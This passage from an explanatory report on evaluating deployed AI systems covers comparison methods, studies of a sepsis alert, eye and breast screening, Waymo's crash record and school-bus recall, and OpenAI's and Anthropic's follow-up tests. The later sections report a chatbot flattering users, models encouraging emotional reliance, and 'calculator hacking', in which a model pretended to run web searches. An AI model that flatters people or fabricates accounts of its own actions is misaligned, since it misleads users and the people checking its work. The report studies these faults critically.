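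*Double Clipping* (2023) describes the common remedy of capping the weights. With a cap of 50, eight successes out of eight would count as 400 cases instead of 800. The estimate becomes steadier but falls from 92% to 52%, so the cap has replaced a large random error with a large systematic one. More randomness in the original decisions would avoid both errors, but more users would get the worse option.

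### Before and after, users and non-users

Most systems do not act at random, and a reviewer may want to know the effect of the whole system rather than one of its choices. She then needs a comparison group whose outcomes she can use to estimate what would have happened without the system.

| Method | Comparison group | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The same people at an earlier time | Nothing else that matters changed |
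| Staggered release | People still waiting for the system | The order of release has nothing to do with how people would have fared |
| Difference-in-differences | A group without the system, measured over the same period | Both groups would have changed by the same amount |
| Randomised holdback | A random group that does not get the system | One group's use of the system does not affect the other |

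A before-and-after comparison is the easiest method, and it is reasonable when the effect is large and immediate and nothing else changed at the same time. It is misleading when people would have improved anyway, when the season or workload changed, or when a company introduced the system because things had been unusually bad.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare measure of how much a before-and-after comparison can overstate a system's effect. It studied an assistant that suggested diagnoses and solutions to customer service workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. After workers got the assistant, their average chat shortened from 534 to 508 seconds, or 5%, and customers' ratings rose by 0.11 on a five-point scale. Measured against a randomised control group, however, the assistant shortened chats by only 1.1% and raised ratings by 0.042. The two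 calculations average the data slightly differently, so the contrast is approximate, but most of the apparent gain seems to have had other causes. Most of the workers had been in the job for only four or five months and were probably still improving.

Surveys of doctors are open to similar doubts. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* examined volunteers in six US health systems before and after 30 days with software that drafts medical notes. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, according to HealthDay's *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Linked to Reduction in Burnout*. Some may have volunteered in an especially bad month and would have felt better a month later without the software.

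Comparing users with non-users at the same time removes the effect of the season but introduces another bias, because people choose when to use a tool. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, summarises an emergency department study in which doctors spent 28% less time on notes during their shifts when they used an AI scribe. They used it in only 11% of cases, mostly less urgent ones, and a tenth of the users accounted for 70% of its use. The time saved may partly reflect easier patients and more enthusiastic doctors. At Alibaba, the bias would instead have made the assistant look less helpful, since workers with lower past ratings used it more.

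### Staggered release

A staggered release gives the system to one group at a time until everyone has it. During each period, reviewers compare those who already have it with those still waiting. Both face the same season and news, so these influences cancel out.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial of this kind at UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin. It tested a scribe from Abridge, the same supplier as in the 30-day survey. The trial randomly assigned 66 doctors and other practitioners to join in one of three waves. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* says that the team chose this design because giving the software to everyone at once was impractical, so the comparison added little delay for the hospital.

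Over 24 weeks, the scribe lowered the burnout score by 0.44 points on a five-point scale and cut documentation time by about 22 minutes a day. When the researchers excluded extreme values, the reduction in documentation time held, but an apparent reduction in work outside normal hours was no longer statistically significant. The trial therefore supports the direction of the 30-day survey's finding. Its evidence is limited because all the participants were willing to use the software, and they knew whether they had it when they answered questions about their mood.

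Comparing groups in a staggered release also depends on the system staying the same while the groups join. Afshar and Baumann warn that the supplier controls the scribe and can update it without notice, so the version in week 15 may differ from the one in week 2. Their team tracked other measures of use every two weeks to catch sudden changes.

Companies often stagger a release for practical reasons, which lets researchers compare workers who have the system with those who don't have it yet. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied the staggered introduction of an AI assistant using data from 5,172 customer-support workers. They found that access increased the number of issues workers resolved per hour by 15% on average. When managers rather than chance decide the order, reviewers have to check that the teams that got the system first were not already improving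 faster than the others.

### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a group without the system from the change in a group with it. Suppose the phone company launches its assistant only in the north. The share of problems resolved rises from 80% to 86% there, and from 78% to 82% in the south. The estimated effect is 6 − 4, or 2 percentage points. The two regions can start at different levels, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both shares would have changed by the same amount without the assistant.

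*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Change.org, a petition website. The site fully launched an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada in October 2023, and in Australia 11 weeks later. Access to the tool made the median petition about 54 words longer, an increase of 49%, and made petitions more alike. Independent raters also judged post-launch petitions to be better written and more persuasive.

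The petitions did no better, however. The share that attracted a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3. A review that graded only the text would have counted the tool as a success, but these data are compatible with at most a small benefit.

The conclusion depends on Australia being a fair comparison. Corpus and colleagues checked that Australian petitions had followed similar trends before the tool arrived, but this can't rule out a disturbance during the 11 weeks. Australia held a national referendum in the second week, which could have changed what people petitioned about and how many signed. That explanation is less likely because the results were similar when the researchers added New Zealand and India to the comparison, and when they looked only at people who had written petitions both with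 and without access to the tool.

### Randomised holdbacks

In a randomised holdback, a company withholds the system from a group chosen by chance. Differences in skill, mood or luck then average out between the groups, including differences that nobody recorded. The Alibaba study used this design for four weeks in early 2024, with 2,895 workers who had the assistant and 3,045 who did not. Its main remaining assumption, that the assistant did not affect the workers who lacked it, was plausible because the workers did their jobs independently, most of them from home. In a shared office, workers without the assistant might have copied its suggestions from their neighbours, which would have shrunk the difference between the groups.

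Workers with access used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, so the effect of access understates the effect of use. To estimate the effect of use, Ni and colleagues divided the effect of access on ratings (0.042 points) by the increase in use that access caused (0.228), which gives about 0.18 points. This assumes that access has no effect on workers who ignore the suggestions, and they found no significant effects among workers who never used them.

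On average, customers liked the faster service but were as likely as before to return with the same problem within three days. However, the fifth of workers with the best previous ratings got lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these workers switched between simultaneous chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found small declines in quality among the most skilled workers, which makes the result at Alibaba less likely to be a fluke.

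Alibaba gave the assistant to everyone the day after the experiment ended. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a 17-day test, involving 647 workers, of a more independent system, which Alibaba also gave to everyone the day after the test ended. So neither experiment can show whether workers gradually lost skills or learned to use the tools better.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 specialists, most of them from online platforms. The specialists agreed that the effect of a product change seldom reverses over time. At Netflix, for instance, decisions based on two weeks of data matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 tests. But reversals do occur, especially with changes to the quality of content. When Facebook removed some of its filters against low-quality posts for a random group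 of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. A chatbot that flatters its users might follow the same pattern, in which case a two-week test would favour the wrong version.

Some systems cannot have a randomised holdback. Reviewers of driverless cars, for example, have to construct a human baseline from other records. A holdback can also become impossible once people depend on a system. In August 2025, METR (2026) began an experiment to measure how much AI tools speed up programmers, who had to do some tasks without AI. More programmers refused these terms than before. METR thinks its estimate is probably too low because the programmers who gain most from AI may be the most likely to refuse, which would leave a group with a smaller speedup than programmers in general. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took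 part. A company that wants a comparison group will find it easiest to create one at launch, while people can still do the work without the system.

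## What have reviews of medical and driving systems found?

Hospitals and driverless-car companies have produced some of the most detailed reviews of AI systems in use. Only one of the systems described here, software that helps radiologists read mammograms, had a randomly chosen comparison group. Reviewers of the others worked from records, so their conclusions depend heavily on what they counted as a failure and whom they compared the system with.

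### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is hard to recognise early, when treatment helps most. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, which they can set to alert staff when a patient's score passes a threshold.

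In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's records. They studied 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and treated a score of 6 or more as an alert.

| Hospitalisations | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
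| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67%. It raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations, and 843 of those 6,971 alerts, or 12%, were correct. False alarms occurred in 16% of hospitalisations. Some later summaries misreport these figures. Mondal and Bhardwaj, for example, write that the model was "incorrectly alerting on 18% of patients", but that 18% includes the correct alerts.

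A correct alert is useful only if staff have not already acted. The model identified 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in good time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. The study does not show how many of them would have received treatment sooner because of the alert.

The area under the curve, or AUC, drew the most attention. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would produce an AUC of 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The Michigan team found 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

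### When does a warning count as early?

Singh said Epic and the Michigan team had defined sepsis differently; he did not accuse Epic of a miscalculation. Epic had used billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments, and had dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and discarded scores that came after clinicians had intervened.

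The timing matters because the first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics at 2 pm. The score jumps at 2:15, triggering an alert. At 5 pm, the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A reviewer who checks only whether the alert came before 5 pm will credit the model with almost three hours' warning, although the doctor learned nothing from it. Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023), in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, avoided this by using only scores from at least 15 minutes before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures.

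Treatment can also distort the recorded outcome. A correct alert can look false if it leads to successful treatment, and an alert can also look correct because of the care it prompted. Sepsis-3, a common definition, counts an infection as suspected only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so an alert that prompts both can turn a borderline patient into a recorded case.

Definitions and timing may not explain the whole difference between 63% and Epic's figures, because Epic's patients came from other hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals. The model did worse at those where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. Sepsis is hardest to tell from other illness in such patients.

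### Does the revised model work better?

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The old version kept running in the background without alerting anyone, so they could compare the two on the same patients.

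The new version did better at every site. Its AUC ranged from 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, about twice the old version's share. Its AUC fell slightly, to between 80% and 90%, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

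The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a threshold copied from one hospital could fail at another. The 60% figure also excludes 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because the researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore first-hour scores for anyone without a blood count. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there. Most warnings for these patients would have come too late anyway, since they met the sepsis criteria within an hour.

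Clinicians could see the new alerts, so the alerts may have influenced who got cultures and antibiotics, and therefore who the study counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change and staff had already been receiving alerts from the old model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff at nine Massachusetts hospitals. It evaluated the same scores from 198,494 visits against three definitions of sepsis.

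| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 89% |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 94% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 85% |

A hospital could truthfully report any of these AUCs, but the highest AUC does not mean the most reliable alerts. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, about 7% of flagged patients had sepsis under SEP-1, compared with 11% under Sepsis-3, partly because fewer patients meet the SEP-1 criteria.

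The mix of patients affects the AUC as much as the definition of sepsis does. In two thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and most of these patients were easy to recognise as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was only 75%. The AUC also fell to 75% when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, a common early sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. It did not fall when they used only scores from before the first order for cultures or for antibiotics, so it is still uncertain how much the model adds to clinicians' judgement.

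*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap by changing the unit of analysis. Most studies give each patient one score, usually their highest, so a false alarm on Monday isn't counted if sepsis begins on Friday. This study instead checked, for each hour of 31,951 hospitalisations, whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

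| | One result per patient | One result per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 86% | 62% |
| False alerts per correct alert | 6 | 24 |

The hourly result is closer to what a nurse experiences, but it may be worse than most hospitals would see, because the researchers used Epic's general version without retraining it on local patients. Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual scores over twelve hours and got AUCs of 75% to 85%.

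The studies disagree about muting alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend muting further alerts temporarily after each one, since a hospital might otherwise deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that develops within 12 hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 53%, close to guessing. They suggest that early false alarms muted later alerts that mattered. A hospital should test both the model and its muting rule on its own records.

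None of these studies measured whether the alerts saved lives. A model can rank patients well and still change nothing if staff ignore its alerts or have already begun treatment.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google developed an AI system to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The system had matched specialists at finding the condition in photographs in Google's earlier tests, but it ran into difficulty in clinics. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede and colleagues watched nurses use the system at 11 clinics in Thailand and interviewed them.

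The designers had made the system reject blurred or dark photographs to avoid risking a wrong diagnosis. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, and nurses had long queues of patients to photograph. Some rejected images were only slightly blurred, and nurses thought they could judge them by eye.

The rules then required a referral to a specialist, often at a distant hospital. For some patients that meant losing a day's work to have a healthy eye examined, and nurses discouraged some patients from taking part. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. When the system did accept a photograph, patients got a result within minutes instead of waiting weeks for a specialist to read it.

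An accuracy score calculated only from accepted photographs would not have reflected any of this. Rejecting bad images is sensible where a retake is easy and a specialist is nearby, but in these clinics it burdened patients. The study did not measure how many cases of disease the system found or missed, so it is evidence about how well the system suited the clinics, not how accurately it diagnosed disease.

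### A randomised trial in breast screening

Sweden normally has two radiologists read every screening mammogram. A trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

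They compared the cancers found at screening with "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were about equally common in both groups, and the AI method cut the number of readings by 44%.

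A review of records from clinics that had bought the software could have produced the first column, but not a trustworthy second column. Those clinics may also have newer scanners, more experienced radiologists or older patients, any of which would change the number of cancers they find. The Swedish study formed its two groups at random, so they should have begun with about the same number of tumours, including small ones that no record could have shown.

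This also lets readers question the 80.5%. Although the groups were almost the same size, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. The AI method found 76 more cancers at screening, but its group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Unless chance explains the difference, most of the extra tumours would therefore not have come to light before the next screening. Some would have become dangerous later, so finding them early is a benefit. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those women did them no good. Both kinds raise the share of cancers found at screening.

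Interval cancers are the better test because they are the ones screening missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's main purpose was to check whether the AI method was appreciably worse, and it found that the method was not. The trial is strong evidence that one radiologist with this software can replace two for most mammograms, but weaker evidence that women will be better off. It tested one product in one country and did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

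### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

Nobody assigns journeys at random to driverless cars and human drivers, so reviewers have to build a human comparison from police records. The largest such comparison comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

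The table gives the results for three types of crash, regardless of fault. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the published figures by treating the human rate as exact. This makes little difference because human drivers cover billions of miles.

| Outcome | Human crashes expected over the same distance | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
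| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals account for chance but not for mistakes in the comparison. The serious-injury result is the most fragile, because it is based on three crashes and Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be smaller but still large, at 90%.

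The airbag figures are a useful check on the injury figures. Waymo's cars often travel empty, so they have fewer people in them who could be injured. Airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82%.

### Building a fair human baseline

**Roads.** Waymo takes human crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates, and counts only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, because its own cars have driven few miles on freeways. It then adjusts for where its cars drive within those counties. For example, if human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre, their average is three. If a driverless fleet does three quarters of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is five. A fleet with a rate of three would then have 40% fewer injury crashes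 per mile than human drivers on the same streets, although it would match the city average.

The adjustment does not cover time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the public mileage data are annual averages.

**Unreported crashes.** Driverless-car companies have to report even minor contact, whereas people often settle small crashes without calling the police. US government researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Waymo therefore divides the human injury-crash rate by 0.68, which raises it from about 2.6 to 3.8 per million miles. With this correction, Waymo's rate is 82% lower than the human rate; without it, Waymo's rate is still 74% lower. The correction is based on a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag and serious-injury crashes, which probably makes its cars look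 slightly worse in those two comparisons.

A typical crash involves more than one vehicle. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company's rate is the number of its own vehicles that crash divided by its miles, so the right comparison is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the company look much worse than it is.

The human baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, which is appropriate for asking whether Waymo's cars are safer than the traffic they join. Someone deciding whether to take a driverless taxi or drive home sober in a new car would want a stricter baseline. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, partly provides one by including a separate comparison with drivers of recent models. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for human drivers in general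 and 90% lower than those for drivers of recent models.

Waymo's own staff wrote most of this research, and the company has an interest in the result. It publishes its methods in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can download the crash list and mileage to repeat the calculation, but they have to rely on the company's count of its miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids using mileage by comparing the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. If Waymo is right that injury crashes at intersections fell by 96% and rear-end ones by only 48%, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of its total than of human drivers' total. The paper finds that the two methods agree on the direction of the differences. This supports the pattern in Waymo's data but not the size of the overall reduction, because the mix of crash types doesn't show how often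 crashes occur.

### Why deaths need more miles

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about them. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had only three or four fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, compared with more than a thousand injury crashes.

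With numbers this small, chance could explain even a large difference. If a fleet had one fatal crash where human drivers would have had 3.4, its rate would appear 71% lower, but the 95% interval would run from almost zero to about 1.6 times the human rate. Researchers would need about two billion miles to have a good chance of confirming that a fleet had halved the rate. The national rate is only a rough guide, since it includes freeways and country roads.

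Combining deaths with serious injuries partly solves the problem by providing more events to analyze. But a system that prevented many serious injuries and caused a few extra deaths could then look better than it was.

### Stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. US drivers generally have to wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

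The cars were designed to slow down or stop for school buses, and they did. But the software also had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This feature had caused no trouble with school buses until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

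| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the release widely |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo's monitoring detects |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a correction |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions involving its cars illegally passing school buses. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company's safety chief, in announcing the recall, cited 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have. Both the citations and the crash figure can be accurate, because a car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone isn't counted as a crash, however close a child was. Austin's school district described one such case in a complaint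 quoted by Government Technology, in which a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

One more serious injury would have barely changed Waymo's average, raising the count from three to four and lowering the reduction from 95% to 93%. The total also combines many software versions, so the miles driven before a release dilute the effect of any fault it introduces.

Incidents continued after the correction. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. Correcting the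 August fault would not have prevented this case, because the error was the worker's.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after the correction. That shows the problem continued, but not that it got worse, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period since then has covered most of a school year. For example, if there were ten incidents a month for two months and then three a month for eight, most would come after the correction even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70%. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is hidden in the public filing, and that Waymo says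 it has had no citations since March.

School buses are one of several such situations. In 2026 NHTSA recorded a recall because cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, and another notice concerned closed construction zones on freeways. Waymo's published crash comparison covers only ordinary streets, so it could not have revealed the fault in freeway construction zones.

### What made the reviews possible

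Each review needed a defined outcome, a known amount of exposure and something to compare the system with. The table shows how fully each review met these requirements.

| Review | Outcome | Exposure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first model at Michigan | Sepsis, by one of several definitions | 38,455 hospitalisations | Whether clinicians had already given antibiotics |
| Thai eye clinics | Rejected photographs, and nurses' accounts | 1,838 images | None |
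| Swedish mammography | Cancers found at screening or before the next one | About 106,000 women | Group chosen by chance |
| Waymo's crashes | Injuries and opened airbags | 271.3 million miles | Human drivers in the same areas |
| Waymo and school buses | Passing a stopped bus | Number of buses met, not published | Human drivers, in single incidents |

The Michigan team could count missed cases because the hospital had stored every score, including those too low to trigger an alert. From the alerts alone, the team could have found that 12% were correct, but not that the system had missed 67% of cases. The Thai study found that clinics were too bright without using a comparison group, but it would have needed one to show whether patients were better or worse off than under the old system.

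It is clear when a car has passed a stopped school bus, but nobody outside Waymo can calculate the rate at which its cars do so. Some of the missing evidence may already exist, because the bus in the January case had cameras that record any vehicle passing its stop arms, whether a person or software is driving. If a school district counted both the vehicles that met a stopped bus and those that passed it, reviewers could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers at the same stops, before and after each software release.

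## How do findings change the next system, and do the lessons last?

Waymo fixed one fault that had led its cars to drive past stopped school buses, but a remote worker's wrong answer later led another car to do the same. Fixing the cause of one failure can leave other causes of the same harm in place. Engineers guard against this with regression tests, which they build from past failures and run on every later version of the system.

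### From one failure to a set of tests

GPT-4o encouraged one user's idea for a "soggy cereal cafe". A test containing only this example would soon be useless, because a model could learn to criticise the cafe and still flatter everyone else. Engineers have to describe the general situation, in which a user has shown which answer they hope for and an honest answer would disappoint them.

They can then write many tests that fit the description. The user might bring a business plan, a poem or a decision to stop taking medication, and might ask for praise openly or only hint at it. Some conversations should be long, since a model may hold out for two replies and give in at the tenth. The user should be right in some tests, because otherwise a model that contradicts everybody would get a perfect score.

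Engineers also need to run the old version on the tests and confirm that it fails. Suppose a chatbot flatters users at random in 10% of its replies, and engineers collect 200 of the flattering replies as a test. A new version that is no better will flatter in about 20 of the 200 cases, which looks like a 90% improvement. Rerunning the old version will also produce only about 20 failures, showing that the new version is no better.

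When both versions answer the same prompts, only the prompts where their results differ help show which is better. Suppose the old version fails 50 of 200 prompts and the new one fails 30, because it fixed 30 failures and introduced 10. By McNemar's test, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 450 tries if the versions were equally good. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) applies this test to disallowed content. Someone should still read the 10 new failures, even though the new version fails less often overall.

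The next step is to release the new version to a small share of users. This protects other users only if someone measures the right thing. OpenAI had tried the April 2025 update on a small group, who liked it. Grading a random sample of replies for flattery is a better check. If 1% of the old version's replies flatter, engineers need about 2,300 replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A large service can collect those within minutes, but more traffic won't speed up the discovery of a harm that takes weeks to develop.

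After the full release, engineers can check whether the lesson lasted by measuring recurrence, which is how often the same general situation goes wrong in later versions. They have to use the same grader and count failures per reply or per user, or they could mistake a change in the measurement for a change in the model.

### Sycophancy after GPT-4o

When OpenAI withdrew the update, it was researching users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but this work was not yet part of its release process. Three months later it published sycophancy scores for GPT-5, where lower is better. On a fixed set of messages chosen because they might elicit a bad reply, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also gives preliminary results from real use. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less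 common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

The agreement between the fixed test and real use is good evidence of an improvement. But OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not with the version it had withdrawn, so outsiders can't tell whether the test would have detected the original fault. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced the published results, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only what that grader scores as flattery. The results from real use are also relative, so a 69% fall could be from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 0.1% to 0.031%.

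OpenAI's published tests then covered related harms. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced undesirable replies by 65% to 80%. By November, it had expanded its standard pre-release review to include tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion or mania in users. In 2026 it was also running long conversations with simulated users and checking every reply, not only the last.

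The May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant gives no separate sycophancy score in its safety chapters, and neither does OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for new ChatGPT models. The 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked in real use do not include sycophancy either. OpenAI may still test for it internally, but these publications don't show whether the improvement in GPT-5 lasted.

Two other faults became more common. Replies that encourage emotional reliance rose from 12.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4. Calculator hacking, the pretended web searches that first appeared in GPT-5.1, tripled between the same two models. OpenAI was already tracking calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.4, so tracking it was not enough to prevent the increase.

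*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports a broader test of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, the company's published rules for their behaviour, which discourage sycophancy. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Instant in 82% and GPT-5.3 Instant in 84%. But the 596 prompts cover 225 points, an average of fewer than three each, so the overall score could rise even if sycophancy got worse. The test also puts the older models at a disadvantage, because the rules had changed since OpenAI trained them.

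### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised several changes. The table sets them beside what it has published since.

| Promise | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | Scores for GPT-5 in August 2025, but none in the safety chapters of the May and August 2026 cards |
| Let problems of behaviour, such as deception or personality, block a launch | GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment tests before wide use inside the company; this is not evidence about personality |
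| Hold an opt-in "alpha" test in some cases | The same chapters of the May and August 2026 cards describe online experiments but no opt-in test |
| Give hands-on testing more weight in decisions | Hard for outsiders to check |
| Improve offline tests and A/B tests | Simulated long conversations, forecasts from real traffic, and safety checks during online experiments |
| Test models against the Model Spec | The tests by Guo and Wolfe, March 2026 |
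| Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations | The August 2026 update came with a card that reports some worse results |

The evidence that OpenAI kept its promises is strongest for promises to build tests and weakest for promises about decisions, such as whether to launch. A published test shows that OpenAI can measure a problem, but not that it would stop a launch over a bad result.

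The August 2026 update shows how hard such a decision can be. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for its predecessor, a statistically significant fall. OpenAI released the model anyway, having seen no increase in undesirable replies during online experiments, and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. In April 2025 it had also trusted evidence from real users over a warning from testers, but that evidence was mainly that users liked the model. A count of undesirable replies is much better evidence than approval. However, the card does not give the size of the online experiments, and a small experiment could easily miss an increase in a rare harm.

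### Did Anthropic lose a lesson?

Anthropic made three main promises in September 2025 and several more in April 2026. The right-hand column shows their status according to Anthropic's April 2026 account, so it does not cover work finished later.

| Promise | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2025: more sensitive quality tests | The tests did not at first reproduce the new faults in Claude Code |
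| 2025: run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers | Anthropic ruled out the API and the servers immediately, which would fit, but the account does not mention these tests |
| 2025: better tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing privacy | Finding the cause of the caching bug took over a week and depended on examples from users |
| 2026: have more staff use the public version of Claude Code | Announced |
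| 2026: give the automated code reviewer access to more of the related code, and offer the improved tool to customers | Under way |
| 2026: test every change to the system prompt on each model | New tools for reviewing changes already built |
| 2026: use trial periods, broader tests and gradual release for changes that might lower quality | Announced |
| 2026: explain product decisions in public | New account opened on X |

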